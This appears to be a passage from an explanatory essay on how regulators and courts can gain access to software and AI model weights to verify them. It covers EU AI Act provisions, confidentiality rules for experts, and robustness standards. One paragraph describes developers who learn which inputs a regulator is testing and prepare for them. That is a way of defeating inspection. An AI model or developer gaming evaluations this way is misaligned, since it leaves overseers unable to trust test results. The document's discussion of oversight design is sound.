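The court ordered access to the code and to related documents, such as records of tests and known bugs. It held that a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it, could address the company's concerns. The defence had reason to ask for access, because independent examination had already found faults in other DNA programs.

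TrueAllele is conventional software, so its code contained the whole statistical method. The same order for a neural network could leave the defence without the weights. A lawyer who wants to check such a network should explicitly ask for the weights, the structure and the code that prepares the inputs.

The case also depended on a defendant's right to challenge the evidence against him. A customer who wants assurance before buying a product has no comparable right and would usually have to negotiate access in the contract.

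### Why owners refuse, and what the law offers them

Owners fear theft of the weights as well as the loss of trade secrets and personal data. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and nobody can recall a file once it has spread. Virkkunen's questions show that the Commission takes this risk seriously, so the Commission can hardly dismiss the risk when it requests a copy itself.

When outsiders inspect an AI system, EU law protects the owner's trade secrets mainly through duties of confidentiality. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets, "including source code". Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Act's rule on access to parameters also makes that access subject to existing law on intellectual property and trade secrets. The rule doesn't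 specify what happens if an owner uses that law to refuse access, which could lead to disputes.

The European Commission adds rules for the outside experts who may evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer or a competitor in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must maintain suitable security, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't. The developer may object to an expert who isn't independent or qualified.

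These rules reduce the risk of a leak but can't undo one, so an owner may prefer to keep the weights on its premises. The Implementing Regulation allows this, because the Commission decides the technical means of access, which may include access to the computers that host the model. The Commission could run a verifier there and take away only the verdict. Where a zero-knowledge proof is feasible, even the checker doesn't have to see the weights.

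Secrecy can also protect the checker. The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's access to the model. This makes it harder for the developer to learn which inputs the Commission is testing and prepare for them, as Meta reportedly did when Japanese regulators searched its advertisements.

### Whether any rule requires a proof

The AI Act does not require a formal proof for any system. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. Such a threshold, for example at most one error in 10,000 cases, is weaker than a claim that an error never occurs, and statistical methods can test it with queries.

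The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks at different stages of their life. The assessor has to state which inputs the result covers. The properties discussed include stability, meaning that the decision stays the same for all of those inputs, and reachability, which concerns the states that a system controlled by the network can get into. The standard is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to prove a property or give an outside checker access to a network.

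ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle document, goes a little further by recommending formal verification, but manufacturers can still use other evidence. Some rules for conventional software are stricter. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, require a formally verified design at their highest level, though few products reach that level and buyers seldom ask for it.

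The rights of access are also weaker because the law does not require anyone to prove anything about a network. Both Article 74(13) and point 4.5 of Annex VII require the checker to show that access is *necessary* to assess conformity. If the law required proof that a network never makes a certain decision, a checker could easily show that access is necessary, since queries alone almost never provide such proof. But the law requires only an appropriate level of robustness, so an owner can answer that good test results are enough and that the checker does not need to see inside.
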